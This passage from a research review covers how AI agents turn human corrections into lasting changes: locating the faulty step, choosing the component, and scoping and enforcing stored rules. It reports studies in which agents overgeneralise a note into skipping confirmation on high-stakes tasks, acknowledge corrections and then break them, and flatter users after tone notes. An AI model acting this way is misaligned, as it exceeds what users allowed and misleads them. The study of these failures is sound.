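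The correction rates probably overstate what the reminders achieved. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often agents corrected themselves without reminders in the same situations, and the pilot suggests that they sometimes do. Agents with better habits also did not fix many more bugs, because an agent can use its tools sensibly and still misunderstand the bug.

False alarms were common too. The LLM judge rejected 700 of the 1,841 warnings that an agent had worked in the same way for too long. A needless reminder can also mislead an agent. In one pilot task, the testing program pytest was missing. The unassisted agent installed it, but the agent that received a reminder first tried to write alternative code and went back to installing pytest only after further failures.

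### Why the decisive step is hard to find

ToolPulse looks for visible patterns near the current step. But a user's complaint may concern a much earlier step, and a run can have hundreds of them, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Failure attribution is the search for the step at fault. It usually looks for the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

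A user may object to a step that comes long after the one that caused the error, as in an example from Jiang and colleagues. At step 5, an agent assumes that a network setting is 40 without looking it up. It uses that value in a calculation at step 12 and presents the wrong result at step 20. The user then objects to step 20, pointing out that the configured value is 42. Correcting only that step would not stop the agent from guessing values in future.

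The earliest step involving the wrong information isn't always to blame. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the final count at step 19 was wrong. The retrieved table did contain the missing film, so the fault lies in step 16, but finding this out required opening the table.

Studies can differ in which step they look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the earliest departure that led to the failure, which may come before the decisive step. Experienced people and strong models also disagree among themselves. Three annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reached an agreement score of 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on which of several agents was responsible, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three models labelled 1,496 failed runs for *ReCast* (2026)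 and agreed unanimously on 766.

Current results fall well short of matching the labels perfectly, though no method could be expected to do so with labels this uncertain. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to name the failing step in runs from the Who&When benchmark. Deng and colleagues' method first maps how later steps use the results of earlier ones. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a much simpler program to rank steps by the words and characters in them.

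| Method | Failed runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, short runs (about 9 steps) | 43–52% |
| Asking a model directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, long runs (about 29 steps) | 25–39% |
| Mapping dependencies (Deng and colleagues) | Who&When, all runs | 49–53% |
| Mapping dependencies (Deng and colleagues) | Who&When Pro, inserted errors | 76–80% |
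| Ranking by wording (Duan and colleagues) | Who&When Pro, inserted errors | 91% |
| Ranking by wording (Duan and colleagues) | Two sets of natural failures | 27% and 37% |

The high figures all come from runs in which researchers had inserted an error. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, their program still found 87% of the inserted errors, so it was probably relying more on how an inserted step looks than on what was wrong with it. Results on natural failures are a better guide for anyone dealing with real complaints.

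Even with a user's complaint to work from, it is hard to find the steps that caused the problem. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on 50 telecommunications runs in which a user had objected. It found at least one true cause in 47% of runs, compared with 42% for a model given the whole run at once. Only about a fifth of the steps it identified were real causes.

Narrowing an error down to a few steps still helps a reviewer, who can read those steps closely before writing a correction. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled one in 69% to 72% of the Who&When runs. On one of the two sets of natural failures, the top three suggestions from Duan and colleagues' program included the right step 78% of the time.

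Imperfect diagnoses may help automated systems too. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions. Accuracy on test tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone.

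## How does a system decide which of its parts a correction should change?

Some systems leave the choice of component to people by asking them a separate question about each one. Others have a language model trace a failure back through the run, and still others give the same comment to several components. Agents improved in tests of all three approaches, but almost none of those tests show that choosing the right component caused the improvement.

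### From a comment to a changed component

Suppose a supervisor at the airline reads the conversation about the storm and writes, "There is no change fee under the waiver." A system could turn this comment into a lasting change in five steps:

1. **Read the correction alongside the trajectory.** The comment doesn't reveal whether the agent ever found the waiver. The trajectory shows that the agent opened it, but only after working out the fee.
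2. **Identify the kind.** The comment is about content accuracy, although the mistake began with the order of the agent's checks.
3. **Choose the component.** The document store contains the waiver and the lookup tool returned it, so neither needs to change. The agent's planning instructions do.
4. **Rewrite the correction for that component.** "There is no change fee" would be a bad standing instruction, since the waiver will expire. "Look for a waiver before you apply the fare rules" tells the planner what to do.
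5. **Test for side effects.** The agent should now quote $0 for bookings covered by a waiver and still quote $75 for the others.

*GenEdit* (Maamari, Landy and Mhedhbi, 2025) describes a commercial system that writes SQL database queries for business analysts and handles most of these steps. In the paper's example, an analyst at a holding company asks about "our" sports organisations, and the system writes a query that covers every organisation in the database. The analyst comments that only the company's own organisations matter.

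A language model then checks which of the stored examples and instructions behind that query are relevant to the comment and explains why. It plans the changes and writes them. For this comment, it suggested three edits, two to stored examples and one to an instruction. The analyst can accept, alter or reject each edit and run the query again in a test copy. Accepted edits go through regression tests, which check whether queries that used to work still do, and a person has to approve them before they go live. The system keeps a history, so an expert can reverse a bad edit.

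Maamari and colleagues say they track how many suggestions experts accept unchanged and how many they accept after further work. They give no figures for either, so it is hard to judge how often the system picks the right thing to edit.

### Why the kind of correction isn't enough

Knowing the kind narrows the search for the component. The matches in this table are reasonable first guesses, since no standard list exists.

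| Kind of correction | Components that may need changing | What to check in the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Content accuracy | Document store, search-query writer, retriever or answer writer | Whether the right fact was in the store, in the search results and in the answer |
| Tone | The answer writer's instructions, or the sample replies it imitates | Whether the samples contain the same phrasing |
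| Reasoning steps | Planning instructions, or whatever supplies the planner with information | What the agent knew when it took the step |
| Tool use | Tool description, instructions for calling tools, or limits on what a tool accepts | Whether the call matched the agent's plan |
| Format | The answer writer's instructions, or the software that displays the answer | Whether the user saw what the agent wrote |

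Three airline agents could all wrongly quote a $75 flight change fee despite a waiver. The first still has last month's policy in its document store. The second has the waiver, but its search for "flight change fee" doesn't return it. The third retrieves the waiver but doesn't use it when writing the answer. All three customers could make the same complaint, but the first agent needs a new document, the second a better search query and the third clearer instructions for its answer writer. Telling the answer writer to apply waivers would not fix the first two agents.

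In *NLPG* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an agent searched twice for documents before answering each question. It got 79 of 300 test questions wrong, but it had retrieved every document it needed for 59 of those 79. A system that attributed every wrong fact to the retriever would therefore have chosen the wrong component about three times out of four. Answers had to match the expected answer exactly to be scored as correct, so some of the 59 may have been right but worded differently.

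Even with the full record of a failed run, models often identify the wrong component as responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* tested this on 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Given the correct answer to the task and tools for looking through the record, models identified the responsible component 65.9% of the time and the decisive step 30.3% of the time. Without the correct answer, they identified the component 59.1% of the time. In a separate test, models were given only the components' outputs, without their inputs or the description of the system. Accuracy on components fell from 66% to 54%, so developers who want to assign corrections should record inputs as well as outputs.

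*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that every method it compared identified the component responsible for a failure much more accurately than the step. This helps because assigning a correction requires only the component, but sending about a third of corrections to the wrong place is still a high error rate.

Which component counts as "responsible" also depends partly on convention. If one component invented a fact and another was supposed to check it, the annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* blamed the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error. A developer who followed their label would improve the checker and leave the first component inventing facts, though it would often make sense to change both.

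Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems*, try to make the choice more systematic. They object that when a model reads a whole run and suggests changes, its choice of component can vary from one attempt to the next. Their method starts from the right final answer and looks for an input that would have led the last component to produce it. Among possible inputs, it looks for the one with the lowest value of:

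distance of the resulting answer from the right answer + λ × distance of the input from the original one

The number λ sets how strongly the method favours small changes. The chosen input then becomes the target for the earlier components that supplied the original input. For example, suppose the airline agent has one component that summarises the policy and another that writes the answer. If the answer writer would have quoted $0 after reading a summary that mentioned the waiver, the summariser's target is a summary that mentions it. The method compares this target with the actual summary and rewrites the summariser's instructions to reduce the difference.

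In practice a language model guesses the target, because nobody can solve the formula exactly for text. Zhu and colleagues report better results than strong alternatives on three benchmarks. But they had a reference answer for every task, and a customer who writes "that's wrong" doesn't supply one. They also studied only systems in which every other component feeds directly into the answer writer.

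### Databricks and the PostgreSQL comment

In Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF), one comment can change several components. Databricks built ALHF into Knowledge Assistant, which answers questions from a company's documents. The assistant writes a search query, retrieves documents and writes an answer. Each component that uses a language model can take relevant feedback as an additional input.

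In the PostgreSQL example, an expert comments that an answer about dates should work in PostgreSQL. Later, a user asks how to get the difference between two dates in SQL, without naming a version. The system first has to recognise that the old comment applies. It then changes both the search query and the answer to suit PostgreSQL.

Both changes are useful. If only the answer writer changed, it might have to work from pages about other databases. If only the search changed, the answer writer could receive the right pages and still recommend a function that PostgreSQL lacks.

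Databricks tested the assistant on questions about the company's own documentation. It turned a prepared set of expert expectations into short comments, gave the assistant up to 32 of them, and scored its answers to held-out questions. Feedback adherence (how well answers met the experts' expectations) rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and answer completeness (how well they matched reference answers) rose by 12 percentage points.

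These are large gains from very few comments, but the company reported them about its own product, and LLM judges scored both measures. The competing systems' low adherence is unsurprising, because they received no feedback and couldn't know what the experts expected. The comments were also probably more consistent than those of real experts, who may disagree or change their minds.

The experiment shows that the assistant can use comments when it answers new questions. It doesn't show how much passing them to particular components helped, because Databricks reports no version that gave them all to the answer writer alone, although 32 short comments would easily fit into one prompt. Gonzales reports in *Agent Bricks Knowledge Assistant Is Now Generally Available* that the method is now part of a generally available product in which experts supply questions and guidelines for the answers, but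 the announcement includes no new test of assigning comments to components.

### A separate question for each component

Airbnb avoids much of the guesswork by asking staff about each component of its support system separately. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which drafts replies for the company's customer-support staff, the "agents" in the title. A retriever finds help articles and similar material, a ranker picks the most relevant passages, and an answer writer drafts two replies. Staff then record four things while handling the case.

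| What staff record | Component that learns from it |
|---|---|
| Which draft is better, and by how much | Answer writer |
| Whether they used a draft, and why | Answer writer |
| Whether the retrieved material was relevant | Retriever and ranker |
| What information they needed but didn't get | Retriever and ranker |

Staff don't need to know how the system works, because marking an article as irrelevant sends the correction to the components that find articles. Airbnb then uses the records to retrain the models, whereas GenEdit and ALHF change the text that the models read.

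In a trial, 40 support workers in the United States annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per worker per day. Zhao and colleagues compared the retrained system with the original and with one trained on annotations that people had made in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, outside live support work.

| Measure | Original system | Trained on offline annotations | Trained on annotations from live work |
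|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 results that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between the model's citations and those chosen by people | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Staff also used the drafts 4.5% more often than before, and the time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks.

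Every component improved, but the gain over offline annotations may come from better data. Reviewers found the relevance labels consistent with what staff had told customers 92% of the time for live annotations and 44% for offline ones. The test cases also came from the live process, which probably favoured the models trained on live annotations. As with ALHF, nobody tested the system without the division between components.

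The same trial shows that side effects need a separate check even when feedback goes to the right component. When Zhao and colleagues trained the answer writer only on clear staff preferences between drafts, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. They then kept only the preferences for drafts that staff had used. Helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137. A developer who tracked only helpfulness would have chosen the first version, which had worse citations.

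Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the reports of missing information that staff made during the conversation, and with 63.9% of those made afterwards. Timing made little difference for the other three annotation questions.

### Storing lessons by component

Natural-Language Policy Gradients (NLPG) stores short written lessons under separate headings, each for a program module (a component such as the search-query writer) or a category of task. It doesn't ask people anything, and it leaves the model unchanged.

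After a batch of tasks, a benchmark's scoring system identifies the failed runs. A language model acting as a critic starts with the last module and asks whether it contributed to the failure. The critic can write a correction for that module, pass feedback back to the modules that supplied its input, or stop. NLPG then groups matching corrections from different runs and ranks them, roughly as follows:

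priority = (failed runs that support the correction ÷ all evaluated runs for that heading) × the critic's confidence

If 12 of 60 runs support a correction and the critic's confidence is 0.8, the correction's priority is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Counting supporting runs makes it harder for one odd failure to change the agent. The new set of lessons replaces the old one only if it does better on separate validation tasks without causing too many new failures. During later runs, a module receives at most three or four of the highest-ranked lessons.

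In one case, the agent had to name the occupation shared by Trey Anastasio and Glenn Bidmead. It found all the necessary documents but answered "musician" instead of the expected "guitarist". The researchers added an instruction to give the most specific shared occupation to three modules, which summarised the documents, wrote the second search query and wrote the answer. The agent then answered correctly. As in the PostgreSQL example, one correction changed several components, so the case can't show which change was necessary.

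The full NLPG method outscored the competing methods on average across benchmarks for answering questions, following instructions and verifying claims. The best competitors were versions of GEPA, which has a model reflect on whole runs and rewrite the prompts. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score was 44.0% without lessons, 59.4% with the best version of GEPA and 63.3% with NLPG. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the corresponding scores were 38.2%, 51.1% and 59.0%. All of NLPG's feedback came from benchmark scoring and language models.

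Liu and colleagues also ran the closest available test of whether sorting the lessons helps. On 150 instruction-following tasks, the score fell by 3.3 percentage points when they removed the step that assigns failures to particular headings. The headings in this benchmark were types of instruction, such as rules about format or word counts, and the lessons under all of them went to the same answer writer. The result is therefore better evidence about sorting corrections by kind than about choosing which component to correct, although Liu and colleagues describe it as evidence for module-specific credit assignment. The drop also amounts to only five tasks, which could easily be chance.

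Identifying the right category of error doesn't guarantee a repair either. In another test, on instruction-following tasks, the critic was fairly good at identifying which family of instructions a response had broken. But when Qwen3-8B used the critic's advice to revise 91 failed responses, it fixed only eight. It also made one of 52 correct responses incorrect.

### Is one long instruction enough?

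A system can instead skip assignment, put every correction into one list and let a capable model work out what to do with it. This is much simpler, and it can't send a correction to the wrong component, which matters because models name the wrong one about a third of the time.

Some evidence suggests that dividing work between components matters less than it may seem. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that a single agent could match workflows of several agents that all used the same underlying model. With only one agent, there are fewer sets of instructions to choose between when applying a correction.

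*LEGOMem* (2025) comes closer to testing the question directly, though its lessons came from successful runs rather than corrections. Teams of agents completed 152 office tasks, with a coordinator assigning work to specialists. In one version, every agent received full records of similar past runs. In another, the coordinator received summaries of whole tasks, and each specialist received only the parts relevant to its work.

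| Models in the team | No lessons | Full records for everyone | Lessons divided by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o throughout | 45.8% | 58.1% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o coordinator, GPT-4o-mini specialists | 35.3% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini throughout | 24.8% | 32.2% | 38.2% |

Dividing the lessons made almost no difference to the strongest team but raised the weakest team's success rate by six points. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so they may need the division even less. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the lessons, because the divided lessons were also summaries, which may have been easier for the small models to use than full records.

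The GPT-4o team succeeded more often when both the coordinator and the specialists had lessons (58.4%) than when only the coordinator (53.3%) or only the specialists (49.8%) had them. This is evidence against putting every correction only in the answer writer's prompt.

Databricks has since moved towards a shared list. Its *Instructed Retriever* passes the complete set of instructions to both the search and the answer components, and each uses what it needs. If the instructions ask for recent reviews and a short answer, the search component filters by date and the answer component keeps the answer short. On 198 shopping queries, searches that used the instructions found 35% to 50% more of the relevant documents than searches that used only the customer's question. So the search component needs to see the instructions, but the test doesn't show whether it would do better with only the relevant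 ones.

A shared list of rules becomes a problem as it grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models followed a smaller share of their instructions as the number increased. In one, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules about words to include. The strongest models followed the rules well up to a certain number, then got worse quickly. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) found that all seven models it tested followed rules less reliably the further down the list the rules appeared. An agent that adds a rule after every complaint could have a list that long within months.

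A shared list that every component can read is a reasonable place to start for a capable model with a few dozen corrections. A separate list for each component makes more sense when there are hundreds of corrections or when some components run on small models. Some corrections call for a new document or a tool limit that the agent can't override, rather than an entry in a list.

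## How does a system decide when an old correction applies, and does the agent then comply?

In most current systems, a language model judges whether a stored correction fits the new task, and in some it judges again while the agent works. Agents often record a correction as a broader rule than the user intended, and they also break rules that are in their input. In a test based on one programmer's real corrections, agents followed 55% of the relevant preferences when their input included every rule, and 70% when a checker also inspected their work.

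### Two ways to get the scope wrong

Suppose the airline's agent has stored the correction "There is no change fee under the waiver." The agent applies it too widely if, a month later, it drops the fee for a customer who changes a flight in calm weather. It can also apply the correction too narrowly, for example by charging the next passenger caught in the storm because of a different fare class, and then somebody will have to repeat the correction.

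The wording of a correction often leaves its scope open, as with the PostgreSQL comment in *Agent Learning from Human Feedback*. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) adds that a correction may carry a condition such as "for enterprise clients", which a system can easily drop when it rewrites the comment as a rule. Two people may also correct the same behaviour in opposite ways, so a rule may hold for only one of them.

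Systems overlook some kinds of correction more easily than others. Many systems search for old corrections whose meaning resembles the new request. This can work for content, but a rule about writing "USD" next to amounts doesn't resemble a question about a company called Beta, so the search can miss it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system therefore labels each rule as format or content. It supplies format rules at the start of every task, and most content rules only when the agent reaches a situation like the one where the original mistake occurred.

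On 71 test scenarios, agents using this system complied with 95% of what the corrections required, compared with 55% when they received fragments of old conversations found by a simple search. In each scenario, the corrections were about one company and the test was about another. Vahdat and Vaezipoor wrote both the corrections and the benchmark. Their system also rewrites corrections as direct commands, so the result doesn't show how much the separate treatment of format rules helped.

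### How corrections spread too far

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of overgeneralisation in *RLVF*. They used 100 pieces of feedback that should apply only in some contexts, writing half themselves and generating the rest with GPT-4. One was an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. A request for a Python queue is in scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution is clearly out of scope. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular is "near-scope" because it mentions Python but doesn't ask for code.

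They measured how much the model's behaviour moved towards the feedback on each type of request, and combined the results:

overall score = (change in scope + 1 − change out of scope) ÷ 2

| Method | Change in scope (higher is better) | Change out of scope (lower is better) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Also have the model reason about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
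| Train the model with C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Asking the model to think about scope made it apply feedback less often overall, even to requests that were in scope. C3PO, the paper's own method, trained the model on revised answers to in-scope requests and on its original answers to the others. The out-of-scope figures include the near-scope questions. GPT-4 graded most of the answers, and the model tested was Mistral 7B, which is small by today's standards.

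Many agents have since begun to keep notes between sessions, and a note can spread a correction much further than a prompt can. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In write-time overgeneralisation, the agent writes a note that covers more situations than the user's words justified. In read-time overgeneralisation, the agent acts on a memory in situations the memory doesn't cover.

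In their main experiment, an agent did a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked for confirmation. A scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave the agent simulated high-stakes tasks in which it should have asked before acting. The table shows how often it acted without asking on everyday tasks in areas such as housing, finance and immigration.

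| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The transcript preserves exactly what the user said and when, so the increases in that column are read-time errors. The notes did more harm than the transcript for most of the models. An LLM judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them. One read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Narrower wording gave little protection. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

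Fable 5, the strongest model in the test, was far less affected, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out harmful behaviour, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in ordinary use.

A correction of tone can change how a model judges content. After users described a painful event and asked for kindness, Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 84% of the time, up from 53%. Notes from users who had asked for stricter feedback had the opposite effect, raising the share of sound arguments in which Claude Opus 4.7 found flaws from about 1% to about 60%.

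Agents can also apply remembered preferences where they are merely irrelevant. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asked for resources on Indian classical music, and the agent tied its answer to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts.

Repeated rewriting can remove a rule's conditions. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives the example "Interleave subgoals when beneficial", which doesn't specify when interleaving is beneficial. Votes were not a safeguard in that study, because entries kept their totals as their content changed. One entry had 99 votes and edits, but its content had shifted between at least three different ideas, so the total didn't measure support for the current wording.

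### Having a rule and following it

Even when a system finds the right correction, the agent may not follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this the access–compliance gap in *TellOnce*. To measure it, they took 32 very long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months and extracted 142 cases in which an agent had gone against a correction. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 preference checks and used the other 123 to build stores of rules and memories. Six models then attempted the tasks.

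| What the agent received | Applicable preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus checks | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules did not help. With only 29 rules, agents could probably ignore the irrelevant ones themselves. They failed later, when they had to act. Some acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plans and then broke it, while others treated it as less important than finishing the task.

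One of the corrections was roughly "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Mem0 might store this as a preference for tidying up. The version with checks also specifies when the rule applies (the task may create files) and what to inspect (the final workspace), so a checker can look for leftover files before the agent finishes.

The last condition in the table both stated each rule's scope more precisely and checked the agent's work, so the 16-point gain over plain relevant rules could come from either change. The test also used only one person's preferences, and Zhou and colleagues chose ones that had caused repeated trouble, so agents may comply more often with ordinary corrections.

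### Four fates of a rule

TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built in response, first decides whether a comment should last beyond the current task. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, so the system doesn't store it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project. Later feedback can revise a rule, but a one-time request such as "be detailed this time" doesn't change a standing preference for short answers.

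The system then gives each stored rule one of four fates, depending on how well it can check compliance. The examples are invented.

| Fate | When a rule gets it | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Program check | It applies everywhere without exceptions, and software can test it directly | "Keep every reply under 150 words." |
| Model-based check | Checking it takes interpretation, but the run leaves enough evidence | "Apologise at most once." |
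| Guidance only | It is clear, but no check for it proves reliable | "Think about the customer's connections before suggesting a flight." |
| Inactive | Its meaning remains unclear | "Handle storms better." |

The agent sees guidance-only rules, but nothing enforces them. It never sees inactive rules.

TellOnce sorts corrections by how it can check them, and these groups cut across the five kinds of correction. A format rule such as "use a table when you list flights" can't get a program check because it has a condition. The program checks cover only required fields in a JSON reply, word limits, and fields that must have a particular value. A language model therefore has to count apologies, although a short program could do it.

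In TellOnce, one model call proposes a check and writes three to nine example cases, and a second call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels match the expected answers and the check gets every case right. In a test with 31 rules, it correctly built no checks for 19 that the available evidence could not settle, and it produced validated checks for eight of the other 12. If real corrections resemble that set, most will remain guidance rather than become checks.

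While the agent works, TellOnce can block a tool call, comment on a file after the agent writes it, or request a revised reply before the user sees it. It requests at most three revisions per user message. If the evidence is missing, the checker returns "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance.

Zhou and colleagues tested the scoping step separately on 192 instructions. TellOnce rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task and set aside all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It stored 113 of the 120 that should last, and two judges agreed that it had captured the behaviour, scope and trigger correctly in 105 of them. TellOnce did much better than the notes in Liang and colleagues' experiment, probably because it has a separate step for deciding scope. The researchers also wrote most of these instructions so that their duration was clear, which users often don't do.

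TellOnce selected rules less accurately as the number of stored rules grew. With 47 rules, it selected 93% of those that applied to a task, and 85% of its selections were relevant. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80% and 70%.

### Results on new tasks

In the main test, a language model played three users, each with a fixed profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions, and corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze each system's memory and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, where agents answer questions about a workspace whose files change, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena.

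The table gives the percentage of questions on which an agent broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems in every row.

| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | All TellOnce rules as text | Selected rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
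| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

The middle columns partly separate the effects of the two changes that the first test combined. Selecting the relevant rules reduced violations by 1 to 5 percentage points. Checking and revision reduced them by another 15 to 16 points on ClawArena, but by less than 3 points on the travel tasks, where agents already mostly followed the written rules. Task scores hardly changed.

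Two features of the test favour TellOnce. TellOnce can use extra computation to check and revise its work, and the other systems did not get a matching amount. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, also simulated the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final answers, so if it misread a preference the same way each time, the mistake would count as compliance.

Zhou and colleagues tested how faithfully their method imitates real people, using 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. The simulator identified 95% of the moments when the researchers had corrected an agent and made no comment at 94% of the moments when they had not. But its comment matched the preference behind the real correction only 67% of the time. Simulated users therefore seem to match real people fairly well on when they object, but less well on what they object to.

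In another experiment, simulated users gave feedback on how to complete coding tasks, with less emphasis on personal preferences. After learning from 60 tasks, agents scored only about two points higher (out of 100) on their first attempts at new ones, perhaps because much of this feedback concerned a particular bug.

### Conditions that depend on the agent's own work

LiveAsset, the system that Liu and colleagues designed after analysing 331 messages from coding sessions, stores what it calls intents. Each one has an applicability condition α and a fulfilment criterion β, which are either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). For a request q and the agent's actions and results y, the aim for every learned intent j is:

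if αⱼ(q, y) = 1, then βⱼ(q, y) = 1

Whenever an intent applies, the agent's work must satisfy it. When a user complains, at least one intent probably applied (α = 1) but the agent's work did not satisfy it (β = 0). Whether an intent applies depends on the agent's work as well as the request, so an intent can become relevant halfway through a task.

In Liu and colleagues' example, an agent writes a product review of a hair styler. The user asks how the styler helps on busy mornings, and the agent adds that drying and styling together saves a step. The user wants to keep that explanation but objects to a claim about how many minutes it saves, because they have never timed it. LiveAsset compares the drafts before and after each comment, then stores the requirements, the fact that the user hasn't timed the styler, and the reason personal claims should reflect real experience.

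Later the user asks for a 30-second review, and the agent's draft contains "I save 10 min." This is a personal claim, so the intent about personal claims applies. A checking model flags the claim as unsupported and prompts the agent to replace the number with a placeholder but keep the part about the morning routine. If the draft had made no personal claims, the checker would have skipped this intent.

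Liu and colleagues compared LiveAsset with several alternatives on five benchmarks. The agent repeated tasks on which a simulated user had already corrected it in the first three, and faced changed tasks in the last two. These are the scores with GPT-6 Luna as the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | π-Bench (repeat) | PERMA (repeat) | Vita (repeat) | PAST-Bench (changed) | SkillEvolBench (changed) |
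|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.218 | 0.132 | 0.228 | 0.641 | 0.815 |
| Full record of the old conversation | 0.801 | 0.881 | 0.789 | 0.933 | 0.857 |
| Mem0 | 0.607 | 0.848 | 0.689 | 0.898 | 0.832 |
| TellOnce | 0.738 | 0.882 | 0.728 | 0.749 | 0.806 |
| LiveAsset | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.898 | 0.956 | 0.861 |

LiveAsset came first on all five, but the repeated tasks are a weak test of scoping. The request is the same as before, so nearly every correction still applies, and a system that remembers everything has an advantage. TellOnce did not store some instructions because it classified them as specific to one task. That lowered its scores here, though it may be the right policy for a real user.

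On the changed tasks, giving the agent the old conversation worked almost as well as LiveAsset. With DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as the agent, this approach did better on PAST-Bench, scoring 0.957 against LiveAsset's 0.866. For someone with a few relevant conversations and a capable model, giving the agent the full conversations is a strong alternative to a system of rules.

The stored explanations seem to help. When Liu and colleagues removed them but kept the requirements, facts and checks, scores on the repeated tasks fell by 3 to 14 percentage points. The checker's main weakness was missing problems. In a closer analysis of 20 π-Bench tasks, the agents fixed 18 of the 19 unmet requirements that the checker found, but it had missed most of the remaining failures.

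Checking also costs money, because models charge by the token. The table shows the average number of tokens used on the three repeated-task benchmarks.

| Method | Per run, GPT-6 Luna | Per run, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Building the memory, per learning task (GPT-6 Luna) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 154,000 | 244,000 | None |
| Full record | 293,000 | 277,000 | None |
| Mem0 | 156,000 | 308,000 | 107,000 |
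| TellOnce | 372,000 | 511,000 | 58,000 |
| LiveAsset | 206,000 | 367,000 | 66,000 |

LiveAsset used a third more tokens per run than an agent without memory on one model, and half more on the other. TellOnce used more than twice as many on both.

The simulated users in this study could see the benchmarks' scoring criteria and complained when the agents didn't meet them. Through these corrections, the agents learned much of what the test would measure. Liu and colleagues modelled the style of the complaints on real messages but, unlike Zhou and colleagues, give no figures for how closely the simulation matched real users.

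### Simpler memories

TellOnce and LiveAsset leave the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. Two other studies also left the weights unchanged, but used much simpler memories and no separate compliance checker.

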